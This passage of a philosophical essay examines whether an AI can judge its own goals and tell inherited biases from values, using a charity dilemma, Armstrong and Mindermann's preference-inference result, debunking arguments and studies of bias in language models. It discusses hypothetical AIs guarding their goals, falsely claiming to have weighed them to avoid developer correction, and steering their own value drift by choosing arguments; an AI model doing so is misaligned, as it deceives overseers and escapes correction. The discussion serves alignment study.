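These cases don't contradict Everitt and colleagues' proof, which assumes that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. In their model, therefore, nobody can reward or punish an agent for its goals. When other agents can read its goals, changing them can affect how those agents treat it as well as how it later acts, and this can make the change worthwhile. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives more examples. A system that had become very poor might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather let the victor rewrite some of its goals than be destroyed and lose them all.

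### Keeping a goal is not judging it correct

In all these cases, the agent decides whether to keep its goal without considering whether the goal is good. Imagine a thousand AIs, each trying to maximise a different thing over the long run. One wants people to be healthy, another wants paperclips and a third wants people to suffer. If each can foresee the results of changing its goal and none is under threat, nearly all will keep their goals. An AI is therefore about as likely to keep a bad goal as a good one, so its decision to keep a goal is no evidence that the goal is good, however intelligent the AI is and however long it thought.

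Stephen White discusses a related objection, called "bootstrapping", in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020). The objection is to the idea that intending an end is enough to give someone a reason to take the means. If intending were enough, people could create reasons for pointless or terrible acts simply by deciding to aim at them. An AI that treated having a goal as a reason in favour of that goal would be making this mistake.

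An AI can choose to keep its goal without rationalising. A paperclip AI that says it will go on wanting paperclips because otherwise there would be fewer of them has given the true reason for its choice, so it isn't rationalising by the definition used here. It would be rationalising if it claimed to have compared paperclips with ecosystems on their merits and found paperclips more valuable, when its only standard was the number of paperclips. It might have an instrumental reason to claim this if its developers were likely to correct a goal that they thought nobody had examined.

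Giving up a goal is no better evidence of good judgement than keeping one. The AI that yields to Häggström's ultimatum ends up protecting ecosystems, which many people would call an improvement, but it would have switched to burning forests for the same number of paperclips. To reason about whether its goal is correct, an AI would have to use some standard other than the goal itself, such as its other values or the reasons that Parfit thought hold for everyone. An assistant that defends seeking approval by arguing that people would disapprove if it stopped is still judging the goal by its own standard.

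## Could an AI tell its inherited biases from its values?

Suppose the charity's AI system has $5,000 left. It can pay for an operation that will save Leila, a seven-year-old whose photograph and story are in its files, or buy medicine that will save five other children, although nobody can tell in advance which five. It pays for the operation. The system then checks its records and finds that it always favours one child whose name and face it knows over five it can't identify, but saves the five when the one child is also anonymous.

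The system may have picked up this tendency in training. People write more movingly about one sick child than about a death rate, and raters may have liked answers that showed the same feeling. The tendency could be an inherited bias, a systematic distortion that an AI picks up from human text or feedback. If so, the system should get rid of it. But the system may care specially about people it has come to know, as a doctor cares about the patient in front of her, and then getting rid of the tendency would mean removing one of its own values. The system can't decide between these by appealing to its final goal of helping people, because the question is whether that goal includes special concern for people like Leila.

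### One choice, several explanations

Behaviour can't settle it either, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what people do and infers what they want. This would be easier if people always chose the best means to their ends, but they make mistakes, and often the same mistakes again and again. The observer therefore has to work out two unknowns at once. One is the reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The other is the planner p, which turns those numbers into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. Together they produce a policy π, a rule that picks an action for every situation:

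p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. At least four combinations of planner and reward would lead the charity's system to pay for Leila's operation:

| System | Reward for saving Leila | Reward for saving the five | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 6 | 5 | Takes the higher reward |
| Biased | 1 | 5 | Adds 5 to any option with a named child, then takes the higher total |
| Perverse | −6 | −5 | Takes the lower reward |
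| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of instructions, whatever the rewards |

All four also save the five when Leila is anonymous. The loyal system then gives saving her a reward of only 1, the biased system has no name to react to, the perverse system compares −1 with −5 and chooses the lower, and the indifferent system has an instruction for this case too. Yet they need very different treatment. Removing the tendency would help the biased system achieve its goals but stop the loyal one from achieving its own. The perverse system gives saving children a negative reward, and saves them only because it pursues its goals so badly.

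Anyone can construct a perverse twin for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A rational agent that wants something behaves identically in every situation to an anti-rational agent that wants the opposite and always acts against its own goals. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since one can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. If a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its result could fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

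### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Putting minus signs in front of the planner and the reward function makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity can't separate the loyal system from the perverse one.

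Favouring simpler explanations may also count against the biased system even if that is the true explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the one with the indifferent system contains almost nothing else. An explanation based on bias must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was in each person. A shorter program can describe an agent that wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake.

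The argument about minus signs is the more secure of the two. It depends only on using a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy, although one could invent a peculiar language in which it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. They couldn't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem.

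### Assumptions that could decide

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but it might supply the rest once a few are in place.

Some assumptions are easy to accept, such as that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want. If so, the charity's system is probably not perverse, but it could still be either loyal or biased. Many researchers assume that an agent's errors are random, so that it picks better options more often than worse ones. Random errors would sometimes favour the five, but the system favours the named child every time, so on this assumption it must be loyal. The same reasoning would count every systematic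 bias as a value. If we assume instead that knowing a child's name can't make her life matter more, the system is biased, but that assumption is disputed.

If we ask the system whether it regrets its choice, its answer is also behaviour, and it could have learned to express regret because raters approved of it. To treat the regret as a sign of its values, we have to assume that, on this subject, what it says is a better guide to those values than how it spends money.

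### Would it help to look inside?

An AI that could inspect its own workings might be better than an outside observer at telling its biases from its values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is strong and loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that she will. These goals are opposites, and we can't tell from this one move which she has. But if Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when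 she is likely to win or to lose.

This works only if the names in the code are accurate. A quantity labelled "chance of winning" might be something else, and the parts of a brain or a neural network have no labels.

The charity's system might discover that Leila's photograph makes it overestimate how many children the operation will save. It could correct this factual error, which an outsider might have missed, by its own standards. But suppose the photograph instead adds 5 to Leila's total just before the system chooses. The loyal system and the biased one both get 6, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether the added 5 is part of what her life is worth to the system or a distortion of it.

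An AI can also experiment on itself in ways that people can't. It could run a thousand copies of itself, remove the photograph from half the files and compare the results. This would help it avoid the mistake Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made when they explained their choice of stockings. The AI would then know that the photograph causes its choice, but it would still have to decide whether the photograph is a good reason for that choice.

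### Judging a belief by its origin

An AI could perhaps tell whether a tendency is a bias or a value by looking at how it acquired the tendency. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief or value lacks support because its cause doesn't track the truth. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes the best-known illustration, by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You have always believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Then you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but you no longer have grounds for your belief until you check it some other way.

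Sharon Street applied this kind of reasoning to human values in general in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's offspring was right.

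Street argues against moral realists, who believe in independent moral truths. They have to explain how natural selection is related to those truths. If there is no relation, it would take extraordinary luck for evolution to have led us to the right values. Realists may instead hold that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, since there is a simpler explanation. Returning favours helped our ancestors because others then kept helping them, and this would have worked whether or not anyone has a moral reason to return a favour.

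She concludes that realism is false, and she doesn't think we should give up our values. If what is valuable depends on what we would value after reflection, there is no separate truth that evolution could have led us to miss. So the force of the pill case for the charity's system depends on what sort of mistake the system is worried about. If there is an independent truth about whether Leila should come first, the system needs some reason to think its training was connected with that truth. If the answer depends on the system's own attitudes, the fact that they came from training is not in itself an objection. But its concern for Leila might still not survive reflection on where that concern came from.

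### Can debunking be selective?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two conflicting principles equally convincing: egoism, on which each person should pursue only her own good, and universal benevolence, on which one individual's good matters no more than another's. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the utilitarian philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argued that an evolutionary explanation undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. Evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our families, they thought, but it can't explain a belief in universal benevolence, which would not have helped our ancestors survive. They attributed that belief to a general ability to reason, which evolution favoured because it is useful in many other ways.

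If they are right, the charity's system has a way to decide. It should save the five, because its concern for Leila seems related to human partiality, while the principle that every child counts equally seems to come from reason.

The argument against partiality also threatens the belief that pain is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, pointed out that universal benevolence gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. The most obvious candidate is freedom from suffering, but hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad, since creatures that didn't mind injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the badness of pain, and the impartial reasoner no longer has grounds for saving anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that pain still seems bad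 on careful reflection, but many people would say that putting their own children first still seems right too. So either the argument undermines both beliefs or some reply defends both.

Egoism might also escape an evolutionary debunking argument. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, observes that evolution should favour people who care about themselves and their relatives, so it doesn't explain pure egoism any better than pure impartiality. Crisp has still come to trust impartiality more, for a reason that has little to do with evolution. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. The first group seem less rational to him. This is a direct judgement about which considerations matter, and it doesn't depend on a debunking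 argument. A similar judgement would count against giving Leila extra weight because of who she is.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, gives a more general version of the objection. A common response to Street is that her argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief, which few people want to give up. This problem is even more obvious for an AI, because the training that gave it its values also taught it what counts as good evidence.

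Sinclair questions the step from "we can explain this belief without assuming that it is true" to "this belief is unjustified". We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing the belief. Or suppose someone judges that Jones's act of torture is wrong because it causes the victim unwanted agony. We can explain her judgement by her evolved moral sense and the victim's agony, without mentioning wrongness. But if the agony is what makes the act wrong, her judgement depends on what makes it wrong, and she wouldn't have made it if the act had been harmless. Sinclair admits that this reply is somewhat unsettling, since it assumes that torture is wrong. But he thinks it is fair, because anyone trying to debunk the judgement has to show that she would have made it whatever the moral facts were.

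A narrower use of debunking seems more promising. The system can ask what its concern responds to instead of whether training caused it, since training caused everything about it. Its concern for Leila responds partly to her dying and partly to somebody having taken her photograph. Few people would claim that a photograph makes a child's life more important. If the system thinks that having come to know her matters, it can test this by giving some copies of itself her full history without a picture, and others a picture without a history. If only the copies with the picture showed concern, that concern would be hard to defend as loyalty. But the experiment works only because the system already accepts that knowing someone might matter and that owning a picture of her doesn't.

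### Debunking what humans taught

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, considered what might happen if an AI applied debunking arguments to values it had learned from people. It would know that humans had chosen its initial values, that natural selection had shaped those humans, and that people often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. It might therefore reject any attempt to give it human values. Children sometimes reject a religious or political upbringing because they think they know better than their parents or that their parents put unfair pressure on them, and an AI might come to think both of these things about humans.

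Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing debunking arguments from the training data. The premises are scattered through science and philosophy, and a capable AI could reconstruct the arguments from them. It might also notice the gap and infer that its developers were hiding a good argument. Training it to accept only sound debunking arguments would also be risky, since it might apply their reasoning too widely. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal feeling might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

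The origin of a belief discredits it only if the process would have produced the same belief whether or not it was true. If Joyce's imaginary Waterloo pill had been made by a careful historian who put only true beliefs into pills, learning about it would be a reason to keep the belief. Developers really do reward answers that people like, and they keep records of it, but this doesn't discredit every disposition that results, because raters are sometimes like that historian. They can usually tell whether an answer fixed their computer, so they approve of working advice much more often than useless advice. An AI's disposition to give working advice therefore gets some support from its origin. When raters judge praise for a business plan, they may approve just as often if the plan is bad. Their approval then carries no information about the plan, and a disposition to praise it has no more support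 than a belief from an ordinary pill.

The case of Leila falls somewhere in between. Raters who were moved by her photograph would probably have approved of saving her whether or not it was right to put her first, so their approval is poor evidence on that question. But the same raters would also have approved of saving a child rather than buying new office furniture, and that approval seems to be better evidence of what is right. The system can therefore discount the raters' approval on some subjects and not others, but only if it has some independent idea of what they could judge correctly. It has that for computer repairs, but for moral questions it has mostly other people's views, which it also learned in training.

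A debunking argument can affect what the system should do even if it doesn't settle who is right. Suppose the system starts out 90% confident in the loyal system's rewards in the table and 10% confident in the biased system's rewards, in which Leila counts for 1. Saving her then has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, which is more than the 5 for saving the five. If the argument lowers its confidence in the loyal system's rewards to 60%, the expected value of saving Leila falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, and the system should save the five, although it still thinks its special concern for her is probably legitimate. Dale and Saad describe this way of handling moral uncertainty along with a rival called My Favourite Theory, under which one follows the view one finds most credible. A system using that rule would still save Leila. The expected-value calculation also assumes that one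 can compare numbers from different moral views on a single scale, and there is no generally accepted way to do that.

### Using inherited values to judge inherited values

Street considered the reply that people can correct for evolution's influence on their values by thinking, as a sailor with a compass can correct for the wind. She answered that people can only judge some of their values by others. If evolution has distorted all of them, the values people judge by are distorted too, which Street compared to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". An AI that asked whether its concern for Leila was fair would be relying on an idea of fairness that it learned in the same training.

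Street presents this as a feature of reflective equilibrium, which she considers the only method available in ethics. It is the same mutual adjustment that Richardson used to specify vague goals. The American philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls made the idea famous by applying it to rules of inference and principles of justice, respectively. Crisp rejects the method, partly because it can let people keep their inherited opinions without asking where they came from, and relies instead on principles that seem self-evident to reason. But an AI's sense of what is self-evident also came from its training, so Crisp's approach doesn't avoid the circularity.

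Some circularity is unavoidable in any subject. Kahane reports that Street's opponents make this point about perception and mathematics. We can't show that our senses are reliable, for example, without at some stage trusting what we see. A faculty can also sometimes reveal its own faults. People can find the blind spot in each eye by covering the other and watching a dot disappear. Similarly, the charity's system can use its inherited interest in consistency to notice that its treatment of Leila conflicts with its treatment of anonymous children.

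Checking one value against others can expose a fault confined to a few values, but it fails when the values used for the check are wrong in the same way. Agreement among three witnesses is likewise much weaker evidence if one lawyer coached them all than if they saw the accident separately. If training had taught the system to value vivid stories, and also to treat being moved by a story as a sign of moral insight, the two would support each other, and the system would find no conflict that gave it reason to look further.

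### Where reflection starts

The conclusions a system reaches by reflection can also depend on which judgement it starts from. Suppose it accepts three judgements: that every life counts equally, that a mother may save her own child before five strangers, and that it was right to save Leila. If it starts from equality, it will probably conclude that saving Leila was a mistake, and that the mother's choice is forgivable but wrong. If it starts from the mother's case, it may conclude that relationships can justify partiality, that reading Leila's file created a relationship of a kind, and that equality is a rule for choosing between strangers. Either way, it ends with consistent views and, judged by those views, it reasoned well.

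People's reflection seems similarly unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of questions altered how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people said which choices between gambles were rational, and some reversed their answers after the researchers argued with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply ask people which of their tendencies are biases, because the answer depends partly on what they experienced beforehand.

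Dale and Saad warn that an AI might seek out the debunking arguments that would change its values in ways it preferred. Even if each change were acceptable on its own, a long enough series might leave the AI with values that its developers would never have accepted. The AI would be rationalising even if every argument it used were good, because it would have chosen which arguments to consider, and when, based on the values it wanted to end up with.

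One safeguard would be to have many copies of the system reflect on the same questions in different random orders. Conclusions that all the copies reached wouldn't depend on the order, though they might still depend on the copies' shared training. Dale and Saad propose something similar, an AI parliament whose members have different outlooks and can act only when most or all of them agree. Their toy example uses three copies of GPT-4, one trained further as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral rules and one as a defender of common sense. Copies of one model have a lot in common whatever positions they defend, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Dale and Saad also suggest building members with different designs and training data, which should make their agreement stronger evidence.

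If the copies split evenly over Leila, the system's inherited values may not determine whether special concern for her is one of them. More of the same reflection would then be unlikely to settle the question, and the system, or the people responsible for it, would have to choose. Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, and asked a person before doing anything drastic, because people can correct a stubborn AI later but might not survive one that had argued itself into something terrible. That is sensible advice about large changes of values, but it helps less with the $5,000, since a parliament that required unanimity and couldn't reach it would leave all six children to die. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach is much less appealing where waiting is dangerous, as in combat or motorway driving.

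## Do human biases in AI models shrink as the models improve?

The charity's AI system is imaginary, but researchers have found many human biases in real language models. They mostly use a method psychologists developed for people. They write two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as whether a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and check whether the answer changes. If such biases fade as models become more capable, an advanced AI might lose most of its inherited distortions without having to recognise them. If they persist, the AI would have to examine its distorted goals using judgement that is also distorted.

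### A preference for doing nothing

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures omission bias by presenting a dilemma in two versions, in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. In the example it uses to explain this, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in agony. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it painlessly is waiting for your decision, and the question is whether to ask the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless you object, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live will do the reverse. The paper counts a model as biased if it answers no to both, because that leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other.

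*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that language models show this bias more strongly than people do. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compares GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas.

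Cheung and her co-authors also found that the models are biased towards answering "no", even when rewording the question reverses what "no" means. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias tends to answer no both when asked whether she should leave the call to help and when asked whether she should stay on the call rather than help. In a study based on posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, switching between "for doing X" and "if I don't do X" changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The same article reports that the difference for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

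Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the bias towards "no" is still a warning. It is so much weaker in people that models can't simply have copied it from them, and an AI that checked itself only for the biases listed in a psychology textbook would miss it.

Omission bias is also hard to classify as a mistake. Someone might answer no to both questions about the deer on principle, because she thinks people should generally avoid interfering. Someone who merely shrinks from acting would give the same answers, so the answers alone don't reveal which of the two is responding. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. The bias towards "no" is easier to call a mistake, since no principle could recommend both leaving the call and staying on it.

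### Where the biases enter

A model could pick up a bias from the text it first learns to predict, or later, when developers train it to be an assistant. Cheung and her co-authors found evidence for the later stage. The version of Llama 3.1 tuned for conversation was biased, while the version that had only learned to predict text was not, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Developers may therefore have introduced the biases while trying to make the model behave well.

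Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about biases in general. They took two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different collections of instructions and sample answers. They then tuned each model on both collections, and repeated this three times with different random settings. If biases come from the tuning data rather than the text the models were first trained on, they should have moved with the data instead of staying with the model.

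The biases mostly persisted after the swap. One test measures belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether someone judges the argument valid. Scores range from −1 to 1, with positive scores in the human direction. On one version of the test, the original tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the original tuned OLMo scored −0.32. After the swap, most T5 models still scored positive and most OLMo models still scored negative.

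Itzhak and his co-authors compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and testing which way of grouping the points worked better. Their main measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other group. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by their original training text, 0.028 when they were grouped by tuning data, and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. Two other pairs of models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

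A score of 0.104 is low, so even models trained on the same text differed a good deal. The models were also small and old. The experiment swapped sample answers rather than human ratings, so we can't infer from it what reinforcement learning on ratings would have done.

The two results may be compatible. Before any tuning, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero on the same test of belief bias (−0.03 and 0.04). Itzhak and colleagues propose that the original training text leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. A model that has only learned to predict text may also score near zero because it hardly engages with the question, so its score would be weak evidence of impartiality. If Itzhak and colleagues are right, an AI that blamed its raters for its biases would often be mistaken, and replacing the raters might change how a bias appears without removing it.

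### Imitating a biased reasoner

Models learn from text written by many people with conflicting biases. A model can write as a conservative or a liberal, and it may reproduce the errors that go with each. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave eight models each of eight political and social personas and tested them on two tasks from studies of people. When asked to distinguish true headlines from false ones, the models were up to 9% worse with a persona than without one. When asked to interpret scientific data about gun control, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to get the answer right if it suited their assigned politics. Both figures are the largest effects, not the averages. Prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed.

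Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested models without personas. They repeated four studies in which researchers had changed people's motives and then measured their political opinions. In one, people read about an American energy law, and some learned where the parties stood and that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. This made them agree with their party more. Pate and her co-authors gave the same materials to ten models and checked whether the models' opinions rose and fell across the conditions as people's had, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Three models answered often enough to be compared in all four studies, and their average correlations were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17. The other seven declined to answer so often that the team had to leave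 them out of at least one study, which weakens the result.

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that Dash's models were playing a part, and a good imitation of a partisan misreads data as a partisan would. The motive for misreading would then belong to the character rather than the model. A model that isn't playing a part has no party to be loyal to, so reminding it that it must justify its party affiliation would have no effect.

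This explanation can't be complete, because Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic descriptions to imitate in one of the four studies, and these models didn't show the human pattern either. The tasks were different too. Dash's had correct answers, whereas Pate's asked for opinions about such things as fracking. Nor did the absence of party loyalty make the models good judges of arguments. People's opinions in two of the studies closely followed how strong they found the arguments on each side, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. All the models had lower correlations than people did. (Even a high one wouldn't prove that someone reasons well, since a motivated reasoner finds the arguments for her own side stronger.)

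The difference between imitating a biased reasoner and being one also matters less if the imitation never stops. Developers train an assistant to play one character in nearly every conversation. If that character has something to defend, such as its own helpfulness, the model might defend it as a person would, and users couldn't remove the character by deleting a line of the prompt. Pate's experiments couldn't detect this because they tested for loyalties that matter to American voters. A model might be biased towards other things, such as an answer it has already given.

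### Does ability protect people from bias?

The best-known evidence that ability can make bias worse in people comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013). The researchers gave people a table of results that is easy to misread. It might show, for example, that 200 of the 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, compared with 80 of the 100 who didn't use it. The recovery rate is lower with the cream (67%) than without it (80%), but the cream can seem to work because more people got better with it. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to read the table correctly. When the researchers presented the same data as the results of a ban on carrying guns, people's answers depended on their politics, and the gap between the political camps was widest among those who were best with numbers.

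Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why the public disagrees about scientific evidence. The first is that people don't understand science well enough, so better reasoners should disagree less. The second is that people protect their group's views with whatever reasoning ability they have. The results favoured the second. They also fit Kunda's point that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it. A numerate person who dislikes what the table seems to show can look again and find the real pattern, but if she likes her first impression, she has no reason to check it.

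The result can also be explained without loyalty. Someone who already has good evidence that gun bans work, or that they don't, should be suspicious of a table that shows the opposite, just as a chemist should recheck a surprising measurement. Numerate people may be better at rechecking. They would then be more polarised because they started with different beliefs, and the experiment doesn't separate those beliefs from political motives. The finding also needs confirmation from other samples. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) tested it again with an analysis plan fixed in advance. It is still more certain that politics affects how people read data than that numeracy makes this worse.

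Even if the rival explanation is right, greater ability doesn't make people agree, because each side uses that ability mainly to scrutinise evidence it distrusts. An AI would have the same problem if it checked arguments that opposed its goals more carefully than arguments that supported them, and it would be far better than any person at finding flaws.

### Do larger models have smaller biases?

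Larger models show less omission bias. Lee and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on 218 dilemmas. The Gemma model with 12 billion parameters chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma 55% of the time, compared with 30% for the one with 27 billion. The rate fell from 49% to 11% between Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and from 27% to 17% between Qwen models of 9 and 27 billion. The larger models may also have had better training, so size may not be the whole cause. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas that were likely to reveal the bias, so the rates would be lower on ordinary ones. Across all eight models they tested, the average rate was about 30% on the chosen dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the wider pool.

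Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions only 6% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, but it chose to act in both versions 23% of the time, the highest rate. In those cases, it would have had the friend kill the deer if he was waiting, but stopped him if he was about to kill it. Its answers were consistent in 71% of cases, compared with 84% for the large Llama model. This is one way a less biased model might not be a better judge, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue more generally in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

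*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) examines how an earlier message from a user changes a model's scores on tests of bias. The mere presence of a message had a significant effect on all eight models. The effect was smaller in Llama's 70-billion-parameter model than in its 8-billion-parameter model, but it did not disappear.

Whether a bias shrinks may depend on whether it affects beliefs or preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four companies classic questions from psychology. In one, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a guaranteed $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In another, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a guaranteed loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both times, the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people choose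 the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

On six questions about preferences, the more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to estimate probabilities, the more advanced models instead gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. All these models are from 2023 and 2024, and today's may score differently.

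Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have better beliefs because they can learn more of the statistical truth from their data, while their preferences become more human because developers train them on human feedback. If this conjecture is right, the process that corrects a model's beliefs does not also correct its preferences. Some of the human-like answers might not be mistakes, since Bini and colleagues judged them by expected utility theory, and Thornley showed that exploitation arguments don't prove that everyone must follow that theory. But it is hard to defend preferring $1,500 to a gamble under one description and the gamble under another description of the same choice.

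Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors made their answers modestly more rational on both kinds of question. Adding useful information to the instruction didn't help. This looks like the reverse of Dash's result, with models reasoning slightly better when told to play a good reasoner.

### Does more reasoning help?

Users of many recent models can turn the chain of thought on or off. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used this to test whether more thinking reduces bias. The experiment covered six biases and seven models, with five questions for each bias, and collected 12,350 answers. Each question had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant addition. For instance, the test for anchoring adds a number that should have no effect on the estimate. The bias score is

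s = k × (average answer with the addition − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options on the scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer moved as a person's would. If an irrelevant number raises the average answer from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 1.6/10 = 0.16.

Reasoning didn't reduce bias. The bias scores of reasoning models, ignoring the direction of the bias, were on average 0.03 higher than those of matched models that answered immediately, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 provided the cleanest test, because the same model could answer with no reasoning or with an average of up to 620 tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. Its bias was about the same size either way. An instruction to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by an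 average of 0.015.

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly went in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. The framing effect, in which people's choices depend on whether a description mentions gains or losses, was reliably reversed, at −0.34, so the wording still affected the models, but in the opposite way to people. Kraishan suggests that training may have overcorrected the models, though the experiment can't confirm this. A developer who checked only for human errors might miss this reversed effect.

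The experiment is limited because it asked only five questions per bias and none of the models reasoned for more than about 3,400 tokens on average, while today's strongest models can reason for much longer. But *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which compares eleven models, reports a similar result. Reasoning made the models much better at discovering hidden rules but did not reduce their confirmation bias, the tendency to test a guess by looking for cases that fit it rather than for counterexamples.

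The content and timing of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. Lee and her co-authors found that omission bias fell on average when models reasoned step by step before answering, or first stated a general moral principle. It rose when models gave a tentative answer and then had to make the best case against it. The researchers suspect that once a model has chosen inaction, its later reasoning may rationalise that choice.

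### Why a final goal is not like a theorem

AI systems have proved major theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, yet an irrelevant number can still sway some models' estimates. The difference probably comes from what developers can reward. A computer can check a formal proof line by line and reject it if it has a gap, however persuasive it sounds, so training penalises any inherited habit that gets in the way of a valid proof.

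Most questions have no such checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the gap may well narrow. Research does have a slow check, because other scientists can repeat an experiment and a false result will eventually cause trouble.

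It is hard to say what would reveal that a final goal is false. If the charity's system decided after long thought that it should prioritise children it knows, no experiment would show that it was wrong. People and other AIs could object, but their judgements come from much the same sources as its own.

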